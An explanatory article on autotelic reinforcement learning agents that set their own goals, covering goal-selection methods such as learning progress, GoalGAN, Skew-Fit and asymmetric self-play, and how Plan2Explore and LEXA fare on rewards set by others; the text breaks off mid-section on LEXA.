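# Autotelic agents: how well do agents that set their own goals do on rewards set by others?

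## What is an autotelic agent, and what does it mean to test one on an outside reward?

An autotelic agent is a learning system that sets its own goals, practises them and judges for itself how well it did. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed calling such agents autotelic in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their survey draws on developmental robotics, which builds robots partly to model how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. They start from the observation that people, especially small children, spend much of their time on things nobody asked them to do and learn to do a great deal along the way. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes building machines that learn like this as a major open challenge.

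A household robot's owners might switch it on and go away for a month, leaving it no chores. The robot slides cups along the table, opens drawers, and tries to stand a spoon upright but fails. When the owners come home, they want the mug in the sink. Whether the robot's month alone helps them depends on what it practised, what it retained, and how much time it gets to adjust to the request.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

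In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from what happens. At each moment the environment is in some *state* (the positions of the robot's arm, the cups and the drawers). The agent picks an *action*, such as closing its gripper, and the environment moves to a new state. Each such step is a *transition*, for which the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, after which the environment goes back to the start.

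Researchers usually write this down as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function. The agent's job is to find the policy that collects the most total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ is a constant no greater than 1, and it usually makes later rewards count for less. In the ordinary set-up, the agent never sees the reward function, only the rewards for the transitions it makes.

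A reward function defines one task, and an agent trained on one task tends to be good at little else. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) call the resulting policies brittle in *URLB*, a benchmark for agents that first train without a task. If a robot has been trained to load the dishwasher and its owners then want it to sweep the floor, somebody has to write a new reward function and usually train the robot again.

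An autotelic agent faces the same states, actions and transitions, but with no reward function. Any reward it learns from while alone is *intrinsic*, meaning a signal it computes for itself, such as surprise or progress at a task. An *external* reward is a score or goal that somebody else sets and that the agent did not use while exploring.

### Goals and goal-conditioned policies

Colas and colleagues take their idea of a goal from psychology, where it means a future object that an organism represents to itself and commits to approaching or avoiding. For a machine, they define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). The *goal embedding* z is a compact description of the goal, such as a sentence or the coordinates where a cup should stand. The *goal-achievement function* R measures progress towards it. The agent needs z as an instruction to its policy and R to tell whether it has succeeded.

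The measure can be strict or graded. A robot might get 1 when the cup is within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise, or it might get a score that rises as the cup comes closer. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, work through an example with a wheeled robot that pushes a ball. In the simple version a goal is a target displacement of the ball, and the score is exp(−‖d_goal − d‖²), where d is the displacement the robot actually produced. A perfect push scores 1, a push that misses by one unit scores about 0.37, and a miss of two units scores about 0.02. The richer version adds two weights, α and β:

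R = α·exp(−‖d_goal − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

Here d₁ is the displacement of the ball, d₂ the smallest distance the robot kept from the walls, and d₃ the energy it spent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, the goal is to move the ball to the right place using little energy, however close the robot gets to the walls. With α = 0 and β = 1, the only goal is to stay away from the walls. The formula covers a family of goals, so picking a goal amounts to picking a reward function. An agent's *goal space* is the set of goals it can represent and set itself in this way.

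A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current state and the embedding of a goal and returns an action. The same network can put a cup on the shelf or in the sink, depending on the goal it receives. Colas and colleagues call a goal together with the policy for reaching it a *skill*, and the agent's set of skills its *repertoire*.

### Two kinds of intrinsic motivation

*Intrinsic motivation* is a term from psychology. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with two students doing maths homework, one out of interest and one for the grade. Only the first is intrinsically motivated. For machines, Colas and colleagues distinguish motivation by knowledge from motivation by competence, a distinction they trace to *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007).

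*Knowledge-based* motivation rewards the agent for encountering things it does not yet know or cannot yet predict. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example, an agent called Plan2Explore. It learns a *world model*, which simulates what follows from an action, and an ensemble of five small networks that each predict what the agent will see next. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the five predictions, so the agent plans its way to places where the networks disagree and it has something to learn. Once it has gathered enough data about a place, the predictions converge and the reward fades. This holds even for random events, because all five networks settle on the same average.

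*Competence-based* motivation is about control. The agent gets reward for solving problems it has set itself, or for getting better at them. Our household robot would work on "cup on the top shelf" because it chose that goal, whether or not it could already predict the cup's flight.

Only agents with competence-based motivation count as autotelic, because only they have goals in the sense defined above. An agent that seeks surprise has a reward but no representation of an outcome it is trying to bring about, and nobody can give it a different target by changing an input. After a month of exploration, the autotelic robot has a policy that already accepts goals, whereas the surprise-seeking robot has a record of what it saw, perhaps a world model, and a policy for finding novelty.

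The boundary is less clear in practice. Agent57, a video-game agent, chooses at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's score against an intrinsic reward. Its designers never mention goals, but Colas and colleagues are willing to treat the weighting as a goal embedding and so to call Agent57 autotelic. That stretches the word quite far, since the game's score is an outside reward and the agent has already trained on it before any test. Laskin and colleagues use "competence-based" for methods that learn a diverse set of behaviours, each with its own code vector, and "data-based" for methods that reward an agent for spreading its experience over as many states as possible. Much of the experimental evidence on outside rewards comes from these related methods as well as from agents that are autotelic in the strict sense.

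### The loop

Colas and colleagues give a generic algorithm for an autotelic agent. Stripped of notation, it repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes the starting state.
2. It samples a goal from its goal space, at random or by some rule that favours promising goals.
3. It tries the goal: it runs its goal-conditioned policy with that goal as input until the episode ends.
4. It stores every transition from the attempt in a memory.
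5. It draws a batch of old transitions from the memory, swaps in other goals for some of them, and scores each one with its own goal-achievement function.
6. It updates the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the scored transitions.
7. It updates its goals: how it represents them, how it scores them, and how it chooses the next one.

The swap of goals in step 5 is called *hindsight relabelling*, and it is a large part of why the scheme is efficient. An ordinary agent gets one reward per transition and can't work out what the same transition would have earned under another reward function. An autotelic agent has the scoring function itself, so it can score any past attempt against any goal without acting again. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries to push an object to the right and pushes it to the left. The attempt fails at the chosen goal, but the learner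 can still use it to learn how to push left. An agent can also learn from pursuing an impossible goal. If the ball can only move within a 10 by 10 square and the robot sets itself a displacement of (100, 100), it will never succeed, but it still collects data about how the ball moves.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers defined the space of possible goals and the scoring functions beforehand. In the robot experiments of Forestier and colleagues, engineers supplied the goal spaces, large parts of which were unreachable, and the robot had to find out which goals it could reach. More advanced agents also learn the goal representation and the scoring functions. When an agent later does well on an outside goal, it matters whether that goal was already in the space its engineers defined.

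### Testing on an outside reward

There is no obvious way to evaluate an agent that sets its own goals. Colas and colleagues list several proxies, including *coverage*, the share of reachable states that the agent's experience includes. The test on outside rewards has two phases. The agent first explores with no external reward. Then someone else chooses a goal or a reward function and measures how well the agent does on it. Forestier and colleagues include this test in their definition of the problem. The agent's loss is minus its expected reward over a distribution of test goals, and the agent cannot compute that loss while learning because it does not know the distribution.

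"Without reward" here means without external reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates methods whose training objective involves no reward from "pseudo reward-free" methods, which train on made-up reward functions because the real ones are unavailable. By that definition, an autotelic agent is pseudo reward-free, and it makes up at least some of the reward functions itself.

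The test has three forms, which differ in what the agent keeps from its exploration and what it may do after it learns the reward.

In a **zero-shot** test, the agent gets a new goal or reward and has to perform at once. The household robot hears "mug in the sink", feeds that goal to its policy and acts. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, set the strictest version, in which the agent may do only elementary computations once the reward is specified, with no planning or learning. They reserve "truly zero-shot" for cases where the agent receives the reward as an explicit function, and call a method few-shot and zero-planning if the agent has to infer the reward from a few examples. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the agent can do this. People label a small number of states with their rewards, the agent fits a task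 vector to the labels by linear regression, and the policy takes the vector as input. The robot's owners would score some snapshots of the kitchen, and the robot would infer their preferences from the scores.

Sekar and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely. Plan2Explore receives the reward function and then trains a new policy inside its world model, with no further contact with the real environment. This is useful, but it involves training, so Plan2Explore's zero-shot scores measure something different from those of Touati and colleagues.

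The zero-shot test also limits a goal-conditioned agent to outside requests that its goal space can express. "Mug in the sink" is a target state, but the reward for "Tidy up, and make as little noise as possible while you do it" depends on how much noise the agent makes at every step. Touati and colleagues point out that a method built for reaching goal states cannot handle a reward like that when it arrives after training.

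**Fine-tuning.** The agent keeps its trained networks and gets limited practice on the new reward. The owners let the robot attempt the quiet tidying for two days, scoring it as it goes, and then judge the result. Laskin and colleagues standardised this form of test. Their agents control simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a robot arm), with four downstream tasks for each. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic reward alone and then gets 100,000 steps with the external reward. The benchmark reports its score as a fraction of what an agent reaches after training on that reward from the start for 2 million steps. The paper also compares it with a fresh agent that gets only the same 100,000 steps, which isolates the benefit of exploring. Laskin and colleagues decided against a zero-shot benchmark because it would have excluded every method that does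 not take goals as input.

**Reuse of the data.** The tester discards the exploring agent's policy and keeps its log of experience. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) calls this procedure "collect, relabel, learn". An agent explores for a million steps without external reward, and the researchers then use the new reward function to label every stored transition. They train a new policy on the labelled log alone, with no further access to the environment, before testing it. Because the reward depends only on the transition, one log can serve many tasks, and the same walker data was used for standing, walking and running. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly relabels its data with every task in a set. In the flat, the owners would take the robot's recordings of the month, score each moment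 for tidiness and noise, and train a new controller on them. If the robot never went near the sink, relabelling can't supply the missing data.

A good result means something different in each test. To succeed at zero-shot, an agent must have explored well and turned that experience into usable skill. The fine-tuning test of Laskin and colleagues discards the exploration data and keeps the networks, so it measures how much of a head start the networks give. Data reuse measures only the exploration, so an agent that explores widely but has poor skills could do very well on it. None of the nine explorers in the study by Yarats and colleagues pursues goals like "cup on the shelf", so the results are evidence about the value of exploring without reward in general and only indirectly about autotelic agents.

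An experiment can also break the "without reward" condition by accident. Touati and colleagues note that some supposedly unsupervised methods were trained with a signal marking the end of an episode. They report that this signal correlates directly with the later task in some common environments, and that results drop sharply without it. If the robot's practice session stopped every time it broke a cup, the robot would learn something about what its owners want before they had told it anything.

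Colas and colleagues would like autotelic agents to beat specialists on the specialists' own tasks, but they regard performance on later tasks as a proxy that should not become the objective of exploration. Children, after all, do not play in order to pass any particular test. A low score may mean that the agent learned little, or that it learned things the test didn't measure. This seems a fair account of what the agents are for, but an owner who wants a robot to move a mug would need some other reason to let it play for a month.

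The practical question is whether exploring through self-set goals helps an agent achieve goals that other people set later, and how much it helps compared with training on those goals directly. The other question is what the agent has acquired. It may have an information drive, which is a disposition to gather information whatever the goal, even when the information doesn't help achieve it. Or it may have a collection of skills tied to the goals and surroundings it practised in. High scores on outside rewards are not enough to tell which it has, because a robot that spent a month with mugs may fetch one well without being curious about the sink.

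## How does an agent generate and choose its own goals?

An autotelic agent needs a rule for choosing which goal to try next, and with a poor rule it wastes most of its practice. The household robot might spend its month trying to lift the fridge, or put the same cup back on the same shelf a thousand times. Roboticists ran into this problem early because a physical arm takes several seconds per attempt and can make only a few thousand attempts in a working day.

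### Goal exploration in robots

The simplest way for a robot to learn about its body is to send random commands to its motors and record what happens, which roboticists call motor babbling. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, point out that many different commands have the same effect, so a babbling robot may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would do better to learn to push it in ten directions.

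In Baranes and Oudeyer's alternative, SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), the robot first picks an outcome, such as a point for its hand to reach, and then searches for a movement that produces it. It estimates what to do from earlier movements that ended near the goal. If that fails, it tries small random variations, and if it still gets no closer, it gives up. It records every place it reaches, even when it misses the goal. It picks most of its goals from areas where its accuracy is currently changing fastest.

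One experiment compared four ways for a simulated 15-joint arm to explore: progress-based goals, random goals, random motor commands, and an older curiosity method that picked motor commands where the robot's predictions were improving. The arm was tested on 100 points within its reach, chosen independently of what it had practised, by measuring how far from each point the hand stopped. This is close to a zero-shot test on outside goals, although the points lay in the same plane the robot had practised in. When the goal space roughly matched the arm's reach, both goal-based methods ended up clearly more accurate than both motor-based ones, and progress-based goals beat random goals.

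These results depended on the size of the goal space. When Baranes and Oudeyer made it 100 times larger than the reachable area, the robot with random goals spent most of its time on impossible ones, and only the progress rule produced efficient learning. At 400 times, even the progress rule did worse than random motor commands. They conclude that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goals. On an arm with only seven joints, which has fewer redundant movements to waste time on, random motor commands beat random goals for most of the run, though progress-based goals still did best.

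Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot. Twenty-four numbers set the size and timing of its 12 joints' swings, and each goal was a position and heading on the floor. After 10,000 trials, the robot with progress-based goals had moved up to 7.5 units sideways, against 2.5 for the other methods, and it stopped closer to the goals in a test set of 100. Another robot arm learned to drop a fishing float on chosen spots on the water, a task that is hard to model by hand because the line is flexible. Goal exploration found a large part of the reachable water that random casting had neglected, and its errors were significantly smaller after 1,000 successful casts.

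Forestier and colleagues gave a real robot a harder problem, placing a humanoid torso in front of two joysticks. One joystick steered a toy robot that could hit a tennis ball. The ball switched on lights when it moved fast and made a sound when it touched the edge of its arena. Nobody told the learner that a joystick was a tool. Each goal was a trajectory for one of 15 "objects", which included the learner's own hand, the light and the sound. The learner could not affect eight of the 15, and two of those eight moved at random.

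The robot made 5,000 attempts in each run, which took eight to ten hours. Forestier and colleagues compared random movements with four ways of choosing an object to practise on: choosing at random, choosing by learning progress, following a fixed timetable that engineers wrote, and always choosing the ball. They divided each object's possible positions into cells and scored each run by coverage, the percentage of cells that the object had visited.

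Only the robots that chose freely among all the objects, whether at random or by learning progress, found the light and the sound. The robot that practised only ball goals explored no more than one making random movements, because it kept aiming at the ball before it could work a joystick. Practising with one object helped the robot move the next. When the robot pursued goals for the left joystick, it moved the right one in about 5% of attempts, but it never did so when pursuing goals for its own hand. When it pursued goals for the right joystick, it moved the toy robot in about 15% of attempts, compared with fewer than 5% for hand or left joystick goals.

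This matters for outside rewards because an engineer who cared only about the ball would have done better to let the robot play with everything. The experiment was small, though, with three runs for each way of choosing and one for random movements. Forestier and colleagues also measured where the ball had been, and did not ask the robot to put it anywhere in particular. They defend coverage as a stand-in for that test because the robot has a record of how to produce every outcome it has already produced, which seems reasonable for a robot that works by recalling old movements.

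### Practising where progress is fastest

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success on a goal. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s, when researchers rewarded agents for getting better at prediction. From 2007 onwards, researchers also applied the idea to competence.

SAGG-RIAC shows how the calculation works. The robot scores each attempt by how much of the distance it failed to cover:

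C = −(distance from the goal at the end) / (distance from the goal at the start)

A perfect reach scores 0. A hand that starts 10 cm away and stops 2 cm short scores −0.2, and a hand that ends up further away than it began scores −1. The robot divides the goal space into regions, splitting a region once it has tried enough goals there and placing the cut where the two halves differ most in progress. For each region it takes the last ζ attempts and computes

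interest = |S_old − S_new| / ζ

where S_old is the sum of the scores over the older half of those attempts and S_new the sum over the newer half. If the last ten attempts scored −0.8 each in the older half and −0.4 each in the newer half, the interest is |−4 − (−2)| / 10 = 0.2.

Success rates make the effect on practice easier to see. Suppose the household robot compares this week with last week on three goals:

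- "Cup on the shelf" went from 0.20 to 0.50, a change of 0.30.
- "Open the drawer" went from 0.95 to 0.96, a change of 0.01.
- "Lift the fridge" stayed at 0, a change of 0.

If the robot divides its practice in proportion to progress, the cup gets 0.30/0.31, or about 97%, the drawer gets 3% and the fridge gets nothing. Working systems reserve some practice for goals chosen at random. Baranes and Oudeyer's robot picks 20% of its goals from anywhere in the goal space and the rest from regions that it selects by progress. If our three goals were regions of equal size, that would give 84% to the cup, 9% to the drawer and 7% to the fridge. The random share can help because a goal with no progress today may become learnable later. A robot that has never managed to stand a spoon upright might start to manage it after learning to grip by practising with the cup.

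Once the cup levels off at 0.95, the robot's progress on it falls and the robot practices with other objects, so it follows a curriculum that nobody designed. Forestier and colleagues saw this in their joystick experiment, where the estimated progress for each object stayed at zero until the robot first moved it, and the robot's practice then shifted from the easier objects to the harder ones.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a decline counts as much as an improvement. If the robot's gripper wears out and its success with the drawer drops from 0.96 to 0.60, the drawer becomes interesting again, which is what an owner would want. The same feature caused a problem for the 15-joint arm. Early in training, its regions were so large that some were mostly unreachable but included a small reachable area, where the arm had already scored well. As it tried the rest of such a region, its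 average score fell, which made the region interesting, and for a while the arm set itself almost only impossible goals. It recovered once it had divided the space more finely.

Luck can also look like progress. Suppose the robot tries to make a coin land heads. Its true success rate is always 0.5, but it has to estimate that rate from samples. If it compares two batches of ten tosses, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 0.22, which is not far below the 0.30 it earned on the cup. With batches of 100 tosses, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, but the robot then needs 200 attempts to judge a goal and reacts slowly when its abilities change.

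The evidence that learning progress beats random choice is mixed. It helped Baranes and Oudeyer's 15-joint arm a great deal when much of the goal space was unreachable, and the advantage was statistically significant after 200,000 small movements (p = 0.002). In the joystick experiment, random choice among the 15 objects did about as well as learning progress, even though more than half of the randomly chosen goals involved objects the robot could not move. Forestier and colleagues say they had too few runs to separate the two. Random choice may also have done well because their robot pursued impossible goals by repeating earlier movements with some noise, so it could still bump into something. The case for learning progress therefore seems strongest where impossible goals are common and take up a lot of training. OMNI and MAGELLAN, two systems for agents with very large sets of tasks, use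 modified versions of it.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A simpler rule is to practise goals the agent achieves some of the time. GoalGAN, which Florensa and colleagues introduced in 2018, scores each goal's feasibility as the proportion of attempts that succeed. It keeps the goals with scores in a middle range and trains a generative adversarial network on them. The network's generator proposes goals, and its discriminator learns to distinguish these from the goals that were kept. The generator gets better at producing new goals of the right difficulty, the agent practises them, and the cycle repeats with fresh scores.

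With a success-rate range of 0.1 to 0.9, the household robot would keep the cup (now at 0.50) and drop the drawer and the fridge, much as it would if it used learning progress. The two rules differ on the coin, because a goal the agent achieves half the time by luck will always pass GoalGAN's filter. Colas and colleagues raise this objection to difficulty measures in general. They argue that a goal may have intermediate difficulty either because the agent has not yet mastered it or because the environment sometimes makes it impossible. Learning progress needs more data but can tell these cases apart in the long run.

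Other researchers have changed how the agent measures a goal's difficulty or how many goals it gets at each difficulty. Racanière and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to propose goals of every difficulty in equal amounts. Colas and colleagues report that this is more stable than GoalGAN and works better on complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble of networks that each estimate how well the agent will do on a goal. The estimates agree when the agent always succeeds or always fails, so disagreement indicates a goal of intermediate difficulty. This resembles Plan2Explore's disagreement reward, but Plan2Explore's networks predict the world rather than the agent's success.

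### One agent sets goals for another

The agent can also hand the choice of goals to a second agent that learns to make them hard. In *asymmetric self-play*, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2018, the two go by the names Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment for a while, and Bob then has to repeat or undo what Alice did. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

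R_Alice = c·max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_Bob = −c·t_B

where c is a scaling constant. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 20, Alice earns 15c. If Bob also takes 5, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob, and as Bob learns those, Alice has to find new ones. The scheme also mostly avoids impossible goals. When Bob's task is to reach a state that Alice has just reached, and the two have the same body, Bob can reach it as well. Alice would never ask Bob to lift the fridge, having been unable to lift it first.

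In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice moved objects around, and the resulting arrangement became Bob's goal. Alice earned a reward when Bob failed, and Bob could then learn from Alice's movements, which demonstrated one way to reach the goal. OpenAI then tested Bob on goals that its researchers had designed and held back from training, including setting a table, stacking blocks and solving simple puzzles, and on goals with objects that Bob had never handled. A single policy solved many of them with no further training.

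This is good evidence that goals an agent's partner invents can prepare it for goals that people invent, and it is a harder test than a coverage score. However, each held-out goal specified the objects' final positions and orientations, as Alice's goals did. Bob was therefore tested on new goals of a familiar kind, which does not include requests like the quiet tidying.

Two agents that set their own goals can also hinder each other. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) describes doors that open only when two agents each bring a key, so both must pursue the same door at the same time. If each agent draws a goal at random from a list of ten, their goals match in only one episode in ten, and neither can see the other's goal. When tested with both agents given the same goal, those that had chosen independently failed to master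 the full range of goals.

Nisioti and colleagues then let one agent, picked at random in each episode, choose a goal and send the other a message before they started. The messages had no preset meaning, so the agents had to work one out from their own rewards. They came to pursue the same goals and performed as well as agents whose goals were always matched by a central controller. Since the goals and the environment did not change, the difference came from how the agents chose what to practise together.

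### Goals from images and from rare states

A robot in a real kitchen does not receive the coordinates of every cup. It receives camera images. RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), which Nair and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns those images into a goal space. The robot trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, or code, and learns to rebuild the image from it. Because the network also learns how the codes are distributed, it can produce new ones. The robot draws a random code, treats it as the scene it should bring about, and gives itself the reward

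R = −D(φ(s), z_g)

where φ(s) is the code of what the camera sees now, z_g is the code of the goal, and D is the distance between them. A person can set a goal for the same robot by showing it a photograph, which the network encodes in the same way. In this form, "mug in the sink" is a picture of a mug in a sink.

Such a code describes what a scene looks like, including things the agent cannot control. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a goal should ignore changes of this kind, such as the colour of the sky. A robot that draws its goals from kitchen images may try to reproduce the evening light on the wall. It may also put the mug in exactly the right place and get a poor reward because a passing cloud has changed the light.

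RIG also tends to repeat what it has already seen. If the mug stands on the table in nearly every image, the autoencoder mostly produces goals with the mug on the table. Skew-Fit, which Pong and colleagues published in 2020, corrects for this by giving rare states more weight when it trains the generative model. If p(s) is the frequency of state s in the agent's experience, each sample of s gets the weight p(s)^α, where α is a number from −1 up to 0. The weighted frequency is then

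p_new(s) = p(s)^(1+α) / Σ p(s′)^(1+α)

where the sum runs over all states s′. Suppose the mug is on the table in 0.90 of the images, on the floor in 0.09 and in the sink in 0.01. With α = −0.5, the formula takes the square root of each frequency, which gives 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 1.349, gives about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The sink was the goal once in a hundred attempts and is now the goal about once in fourteen.

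If the robot then reached every goal it set, its new experience would have these frequencies, and a second round would give about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Further rounds would bring each frequency closer to one third. Setting α = −1 would make the frequencies equal in one step, but one image of the mug in the sink would then count as much as 90 images of it on the table, compared with about 9.5 when α = −0.5. The largest weights would also go to the states the model has hardly seen, where its estimate of how rare a state is will be least reliable.

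Pong and colleagues aim for even coverage of the goal space, and Colas and colleagues relate this to skill discovery by mutual information, in which an agent learns behaviours that lead to recognisably different states. Even coverage suits an agent that does not know what people will ask for. But a state can be rare because it is hard to reach, because it occurred by chance, or because the agent cannot influence it, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases. Kovač and colleagues (2020) addressed the last case by steering goal selection towards the parts of the goal space the agent can control.

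### Who supplies the goal space?

Each of these methods starts from a space of goals and a measure of success, and in most of them engineers provided both. For SAGG-RIAC, Baranes and Oudeyer chose the hand coordinates, the limits of the space and the distance formula. The joystick robot started with a perceptual system that already picked out and tracked every object. GoalGAN generates target positions, for instance in a maze, but a person chose the axes of the space. Stooke and colleagues (2021) defined goals as logical combinations of relations such as "near", "on" and "holding", and wrote the list of relations themselves.

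The simulated arm had never practised reaching the exact 100 points used to test it, but its designers had already decided that it would practise reaching points. A good score therefore shows only that it learned to reach points throughout the space.

Researchers have tried to have the agent do parts of this work itself. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), the robot learns its representation of goals, but it does so from observations of another agent and is given a ready-made family of smooth movements. RIG learns its goal space from images but measures success with a fixed distance formula. Other agents learn the measure of success as well. Colas and colleagues describe two that estimate how many steps separate one state from another, so progress means getting closer in time. This makes sense for the household robot, because a mug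 behind a closed cupboard door and a mug in front of it are a few centimetres apart, but the one behind the door takes much longer to reach.

Houbre (2026), in *Towards Active Exploration and Flexible Goal Learning*, argues that most systems use a central process to manage the list of goals and track learning progress on each, which makes the agent inflexible and fits poorly with recent theories of cognition. His simulated robot arm has no such central process. It finds new goals by noticing new stimuli among the objects in front of it, and a habituation mechanism regulates this search. Prediction error drives the learning of each goal, a persistence mechanism influences how long the arm stays with it, and a neural switch moves the arm between finding goals and learning them. Houbre reports better exploration and more flexible learning about the objects, but these results don't measure how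 well the arm would do on goals that someone else chose.

An agent can learn its goal space from experience by drawing goals from stored states or from a generative model of them. Colas and colleagues note that such an agent can only aim at things that resemble what it has already encountered, and that this "drastically limits exploration". The designers of LEXA, an agent that explores with a world model, make much the same criticism.

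Language offers one way past this limit. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that goals in language are abstract, so "go to the garden" applies whatever the colour of the sky, and that an agent can build new goals from familiar parts. IMAGINE, which Colas and others built in 2020, learns which sentences describe what it has done, recombines them into goals it has never achieved, and practises those. Colas and colleagues report that this improved its exploration and its ability to generalise. A household robot that knew "put the cup on the shelf" and "open the drawer" could try "put the cup in the drawer" before it had ever seen a cup in a drawer.

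Freely combining words also produces many impossible goals, such as putting the shelf in the cup. Teodorescu and colleagues therefore expect agents to need better rules for choosing among goals, and they suggest drawing on a language model's common sense. IMAGINE learns to judge its own success from descriptions of its behaviour, so whoever writes the descriptions also decides which words the agent can use to make goals.

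## How does LEXA explore without reward, and can it then reach goals that people set?

An agent that draws its goals from memory has trouble aiming at anything far from what it has already seen. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) built LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever) to address this in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. They argue that generative models like those of RIG and Skew-Fit don't solve the problem, because the goals these models produce still fall inside the agent's experience or just beyond it. For example, a household robot that has never opened the cupboard has no image of the inside, and an autoencoder trained on its kitchen images is unlikely to produce one.

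LEXA uses separate policies to find new situations and to practise reaching them. The *explorer* takes no goal as input and seeks situations where the agent's predictions are uncertain. The *achiever* is goal-conditioned and practises reaching images from the agent's memory, including those the explorer found. The explorer's motivation is therefore knowledge-based and the achiever's is competence-based, a distinction that bears on whether such an agent has a general drive for information.

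### Two policies in one world model

LEXA learns from camera images, without reward or access to the positions of objects. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running summary of the episode, called the *model state*. Given a model state and an action, it predicts the next model state without generating the next image, so running many imagined episodes at once takes little compute. Both policies do most of their learning in these imagined episodes.

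Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent trains the world model on every episode in its memory.
2. The explorer practises in imagination, learning to reach situations with a high uncertainty reward.
3. The achiever practises in imagination, with images from memory as goals and a reward that rises as it gets closer to them.
4. The explorer acts for an episode in the real environment, and the agent stores what it sees.
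5. The achiever acts for an episode in the real environment, aiming at an image drawn at random from memory, and the agent stores that too.

A person can then give the achiever a new goal image, and it acts without further learning, so the test is strictly zero-shot.

The achiever does not need hindsight relabelling, because the world model can generate new attempts at any goal. The agent makes the real attempts in step 5 to correct the model. If the household robot's model wrongly predicts that pushing opens the cupboard, the achiever will learn to push, the door will stay shut, and the recorded failure will improve the model.

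### Disagreement as a reward

LEXA takes the explorer's reward from Plan2Explore. It is the disagreement among an ensemble of small networks, here about the next model state:

r(s) = (1/N) · Σₙ Varₖ[fₖ(s)ₙ]

Here fₖ(s) is the prediction of network k, and N is how many numbers each network predicts. The reward is the variance across the networks for each number, averaged over all N numbers.

Suppose the household robot has five networks that each predict two numbers, and the reward is the variance of the five predictions, averaged over the two numbers. For pushing a cup it has pushed hundreds of times, the networks predict 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 for one number and 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.29 for the other. Both sets have a variance of 0.00005, so the reward is 0.00005. For pulling the handle of the cupboard it has never opened, they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 (variance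 0.085) and 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 (variance 0.005), so the reward is 0.045, or 900 times as much. The explorer maximises the sum of these rewards over future steps, so it will cross a familiar kitchen to get to the cupboard, even though it gets almost no reward on the way.

Sekar and colleagues justify this reward with information theory. The information an agent expects to gain about how the world works is

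I = H(next observation) − H(next observation, given the true dynamics)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The subtracted term is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the dynamics perfectly. Sekar and colleagues have every network assume the same fixed amount of noise, which makes that term a constant, so the agent gains most where its total uncertainty is highest. That total has no simple formula, and they use the variance of the predictions in its place.

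Planning ahead seems to matter a great deal for exploration. Older curiosity methods measure how surprising a state is only after the agent reaches it, then send the agent back to a place that may no longer be surprising. Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. Each agent explored without reward for 1 million steps, then trained with the reward for 150,000, on eight tasks from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a benchmark of simulated bodies with scores from 0 to 1,000. Plan2Explore averaged 644, the one-step version 259, and random exploration 155. Dreamer, the reward-trained agent on which Plan2Explore is built, averaged 700 after training with the reward for all 1.15 million steps.

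Sekar and colleagues also ran their looser zero-shot test, which allows training inside the world model. After 3.5 million steps, Plan2Explore averaged 564 over 20 tasks, against 342 for random exploration and 695 for Dreamer. Results varied widely across tasks. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 against 337) but did much worse at making a four-legged one walk (183 against 921).

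In another experiment, Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested its world model on running backward and on flipping in either direction. On these new tasks, it did about as badly as a model trained on random movements, while Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Dreamer, trained on a single outside goal, had learned little about the parts of the world that the goal did not require.

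### Two measures of distance to a goal

LEXA's achiever adds the goal-reaching skill that Plan2Explore lacks. It needs a measure of how close it is to a goal image, and Mendonca and colleagues tried two.

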